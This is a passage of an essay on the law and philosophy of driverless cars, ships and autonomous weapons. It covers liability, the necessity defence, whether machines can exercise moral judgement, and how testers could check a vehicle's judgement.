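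Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays anyone the vehicle injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that users could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all take part in a risky practice. Paying victims before settling who was at fault is probably the best way to get them money quickly. But a company might treat deaths as a predictable expense, so regulators still need the power to stop its cars.

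Compensation also won't satisfy everyone. John Danaher has argued that people want to punish someone after a wrongful death, and that machines could leave them with no suitable target. Punishing someone just because they are easy to blame would be worse than punishing nobody. Prosecutors can still charge managers who hide evidence or knowingly release a dangerous system. Such cases may be treated differently from one EU country to another, and *Regulating driving automation in the EU* examines whether the EU should set minimum rules on criminal liability.

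### Necessity, decided in advance

The defence of necessity covers people who break the law to prevent something worse. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), Filippo Santoni de Sio asked whether the principles behind this defence could guide the programming of driverless cars. He drew on English and American law, including the distinction between a justification and an excuse.

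A justification means the act was right in the circumstances, while an excuse means it was wrong but the person shouldn't take the full blame, perhaps because of terror or panic. An engineer who writes a rule at a desk months before a crash can't claim panic, so the company would need a justification. It would have to defend the rule as well as the result in that one crash.

That is easy when the car damages property or breaks a minor rule to save a life. If it crosses a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a fallen cyclist, or scrapes a parked car to avoid a child, hardly anyone would object to an engineer having planned it. Planning is an advantage here because it gives the engineer time to check that the exception wouldn't endanger anyone else.

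In 1884, an English court rejected the argument that necessity can justify killing one person to save others. It convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. They served only six months, which suggests that the authorities felt some sympathy for them without accepting that they had been right. The same objection would apply to a rule that steered a car onto the pavement to kill one bystander instead of three people in the road. Germany's ethics commission reached a similar view about programming such choices.

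American law is less uniform. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, justifies some acts that prevent a greater harm. Under its official commentary, these can include killing one person to save several. A company might argue that its rule did that, but the car would have to be right about who was in danger and whether braking would have been enough, when it could only estimate both.

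The Code also limits the defence for people who carelessly created the emergency. Suppose a car passes a van too fast, a child runs out, and the car swerves into a cyclist. Even if swerving was the least harmful option left, the company could still be guilty of an offence based on carelessness, because the emergency would not have arisen if the car had been going slower.

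## Is what these machines do judgement?

An engineer who writes a rule months before a crash has time to think, but she has to decide from a description of the cases she expects. Some philosophers argue that a machine following such rules could never exercise moral judgement, however careful the engineer was. Their arguments come mostly from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Only parts of these arguments apply to cars and ships.

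### The argument from rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first one like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
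2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. John McDowell argued in 1979 that, however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgement. Even philosophers who favour rules accept some of this. John Stuart Mill thought rules of conduct always need exceptions, and Brad Hooker, who defends a morality of rules, says working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

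Legal rules pose the same difficulty. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, contrasts the rules of chess, which state exactly when a player may castle, with a rule such as "treat people with respect", which covers countless narrower rules. Some laws depend almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning varies with a community's social norms. Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver has the same problem. Schieman concludes that getting machines to follow such rules is much harder than people tend to think, but doesn't rule it out.

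Waymo's school bus recall is close to what McDowell predicted, because the software mechanically applied a sensible instruction in a case it didn't fit.

### Does it apply to systems that learn?

The first premise seems to assume that programmers must write down the principles. *Should we stop killer robots* objects that a machine can instead infer its own principles from many sample cases. Purves and colleagues considered weapons whose creators might not understand their decisions, so they could reply that a learned network is still a program carrying out definite steps.

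That reply uses "codifiable" in a different sense. If a code is a list of principles that a person could write down, a network of ten billion learned numbers isn't one, and the first premise is false. If a code is any procedure a computer can run, the first premise is true, but McDowell's argument doesn't support the second. He argued that people can't write good judgement down as rules, but a physical process might still produce it, as human brains presumably do without consulting a list.

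To close this gap, Purves and colleagues cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers couldn't reproduce people's tacit, intuitive knowledge. They also mention the view that moral judgement requires consciousness. Both claims are much more disputed than the claim about rules. Dreyfus was also mainly criticising programs built from explicit rules.

None of this shows that learned systems have judgement. A model trained on recorded traffic learns what drivers did, which may include passing a stopped school bus. The recordings also contain few cases in which a good driver breaks a rule. A car with a learned detector may still have a hand-written cost function, to which McDowell's argument applies in full.

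### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. Purves and colleagues hold that anyone deciding matters of life and death should act for the right reasons. They think a machine can't, because taking something as a reason requires a mental attitude that machines don't have.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their main example, a sociopathic soldier fighting in a just war. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses only proportionate force, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason against doing it. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine. They also borrow an everyday example, in which giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful.

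It is less clear why this should matter to the person in danger. *Should we stop killer robots* imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who still picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier would make 200 mistakes and the machine 50. The people spared by the machine's lower error rate would have little reason to prefer the soldier.

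Young (2022) points out in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that real soldiers don't always act ideally either. Drivers don't either, and many stop at red lights out of habit or to avoid a fine. A pedestrian who crosses safely in front of them still has no reason to complain.

Purves and colleagues can answer that they never claimed acting for good reasons matters more than any number of lives. In their view, a machine's lack of the right reasons always counts against using it, but a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh that objection.

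They could also argue that reasons affect what happens next time. The person who gives Mary flowers out of spite will stop when her boyfriend moves away. Similarly, a car that waits behind a school bus only because waiting happens to score best may drive on after a software update changes the scores. This answer is better for the pedestrian because it connects right reasons to her safety. But testers can check whether a car keeps waiting when irrelevant things change, and they don't need to know whether it has reasons in the full sense.

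### Weapons and cars

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would count against autonomous weapons without condemning driverless cars, which many people welcome. According to Dombrovszki, they rely on two differences: cars have a peaceful purpose, and they make life-and-death decisions only rarely, while weapons would make them all the time. But they don't insist on the distinction. They accept that if their argument also counts against cars, any machine making such decisions should have to meet "a high bar", which perhaps no autonomous system could.

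Dombrovszki objects that they never say how many lethal decisions would be too many. The argument about frequency also assumes that dilemma cases are the only decisions that count. Each time a driverless car passes a parked van, it decides how much danger to impose on a child who might be hidden behind it. That decision is closer to the choices under uncertainty that Nyholm and Smids contrasted with trolley cases.

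The difference in purpose is more convincing. Unlike a car, a weapon is meant to kill the person it selects.

Another question is who is acting. *Robots and respect* argues that autonomous weapons may fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but says that the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the weapon is only a tool its commanders use to kill, the argument has to rest on conventions about what respect requires. If a driverless car is likewise a tool a company uses to carry passengers, the reasons that matter may be the company's. A manager who reduces the gap its cars leave for cyclists to save a few seconds per trip is acting for a bad reason, and an investigator could find evidence of that reason in the company's emails.

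### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives a different account of what machines lack. He uses "reckoning" for the manipulation of representations without any commitment to whether the world is really as they represent it. Judgement, for him, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". His argument can be put like this:

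1. To judge, a thinker has to distinguish the world from its own picture of the world, and correct the picture when the two differ.
2. It also has to care whether the picture is right, because it understands that something is at stake.
3. Current AI systems, including those that learn from examples, do neither.
4. So they reckon, and do not judge.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows why the first premise matters. After the taxi hit the woman, its system no longer had an accurate position for her, and it acted on the information it had. A human driver who had just seen a pedestrian fall in front of the car would have wondered where she was.

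A machine can do part of this. Waymo's car in Austin sent a query about the school bus to a remote assistant, so its designers had allowed for the system having an incomplete picture of the scene. A record of people its tracking had lost would have helped Cruise's taxi in a similar way, though Smith would probably want more than a programmed check.

It is harder to make a machine care. Engineers can make the software avoid collisions by setting a high penalty for them, but the penalty reflects what the engineers care about, and the car itself has nothing at stake.

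The step from "the machine doesn't care" to "the machine shouldn't decide" is doubtful. People who care about children slow down near schools, but some of them drive while looking at their phones, and Smith accepts that people often fall short of his ideal. Whether a person or a machine should drive past a school therefore depends partly on how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. Smith advises using a system without judgement only when people are prepared to take responsibility for every inference it makes and every piece of data it uses. That would be hard for a company whose driving model has billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

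### What drivers do in a second and a half

It would be unfair to compare a car's last second before a crash with a philosopher's considered decision. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green's review of braking studies, estimated that drivers typically take about 0.75 seconds to get a foot onto the brake when they know the signal is coming, about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. Individual drivers vary a lot.

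If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, a car at 50 kilometres an hour reaches her in 0.7 seconds, and a car at 30 reaches her in 1.2. At either speed, a surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits her before touching the brake. The driver has no time to compare options or weigh one life against another.

When drivers do have time to react, they seem to act more by reflex than by carefully weighing the alternatives. A 1994 literature review by Lisa Adams at the University of Michigan found that drivers in emergencies are more likely to brake than to steer, even in some situations where steering would work better.

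British and American courts generally judge someone caught in a sudden emergency against a reasonable person in the same emergency, not against what looks best in hindsight. They don't normally make this allowance for drivers whose own carelessness created the emergency.

A driver's judgement therefore shows mostly in what the driver does beforehand. A driver who has noticed children on the pavement and slowed to 30, expecting one to run out, may respond in only three-quarters of a second, which roughly halves the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian. A fair test would compare reflexes, where the driverless car may well do better, and also compare how the car and a careful driver each approach the parked van.

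### Minutes on the bridge

A ship's officer usually has more time than a driver. In the earlier example of two ships on crossing courses, the officer on the stand-on ship has more than 11 minutes before the collision, enough to take several bearings, call the other ship, wake the master and consider whether Rule 2 of the COLREGs requires departing from the other rules. Such a decision is much closer to what McDowell and Smith describe, so a machine that could only react would fall further short of a good officer than of a good driver.

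But the extra time also helps the machine. A master ashore can advise an autonomous ship as long as the connection works, whereas nobody can advise a car in the last second before a crash. Many of the accidents that Wróbel and colleagues studied show that officers don't always use the time they have.

### Judgement as reliable performance

On a functional view, having judgement means reliably acting well in new situations, and consciousness and caring matter only if they improve the results.

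A modest version of this view leaves much of the judgement to people. *A case for “killer robots”* describes Burri's 2018 argument that armed robots don't need sophisticated moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where the robots can identify conditions that make lethal force permissible. An operational design domain similarly limits the conditions in which a car drives itself, although conditions on the road can change after people have set those limits.

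A more ambitious claim is that the machine itself can judge. A low crash rate wouldn't be enough to show this, because most driving is routine and a car can avoid many crashes by driving cautiously, without understanding unusual situations.

Judgement also requires sensitivity to the right details. The car should behave differently when testers simulate a stopped school bus with its arm out and then with its arm folded and its lights off. If they swap a pedestrian's coat for a dinosaur costume, it should still yield. Exceptions to rules should also depend on the right details. The car should cross a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a fallen cyclist, but stay in its lane when braking would be enough.

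The machine also has to estimate its uncertainty accurately and act on it. If its software assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each prediction in a set, about nine in ten of them should come true, including in unfamiliar scenes. When it is too uncertain, it has to slow down, ask for help or stop somewhere safe. A system that reported its uncertainty correctly but still drove into a flood would not meet this requirement.

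Testers should also be able to check the car's reasons. If the car records a cyclist as its reason for slowing, testers can remove the cyclist from a simulation of the scene and see whether the car still slows. If it does, the recorded reason was wrong or incomplete. Vision-language-action models already produce reasons in words, but these don't always match their driving. Human drivers also give mistaken accounts of why they acted, though nobody can rerun the scene with a human driver to check.

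Critics can object that a machine might pass all these tests without judging anything, for instance by looking up every answer in an enormous table. But the table would have no answer for situations that the people who filled it in never thought of, and the functional view requires good performance in those situations.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are right. That is easy for a stopped school bus but much harder for the car's speed in Santa Monica. Testers could ask a panel of experienced drivers and count how often the car agrees with them, but they would first have to choose the panel, and they couldn't use a crash rate to decide whose judgement to trust.
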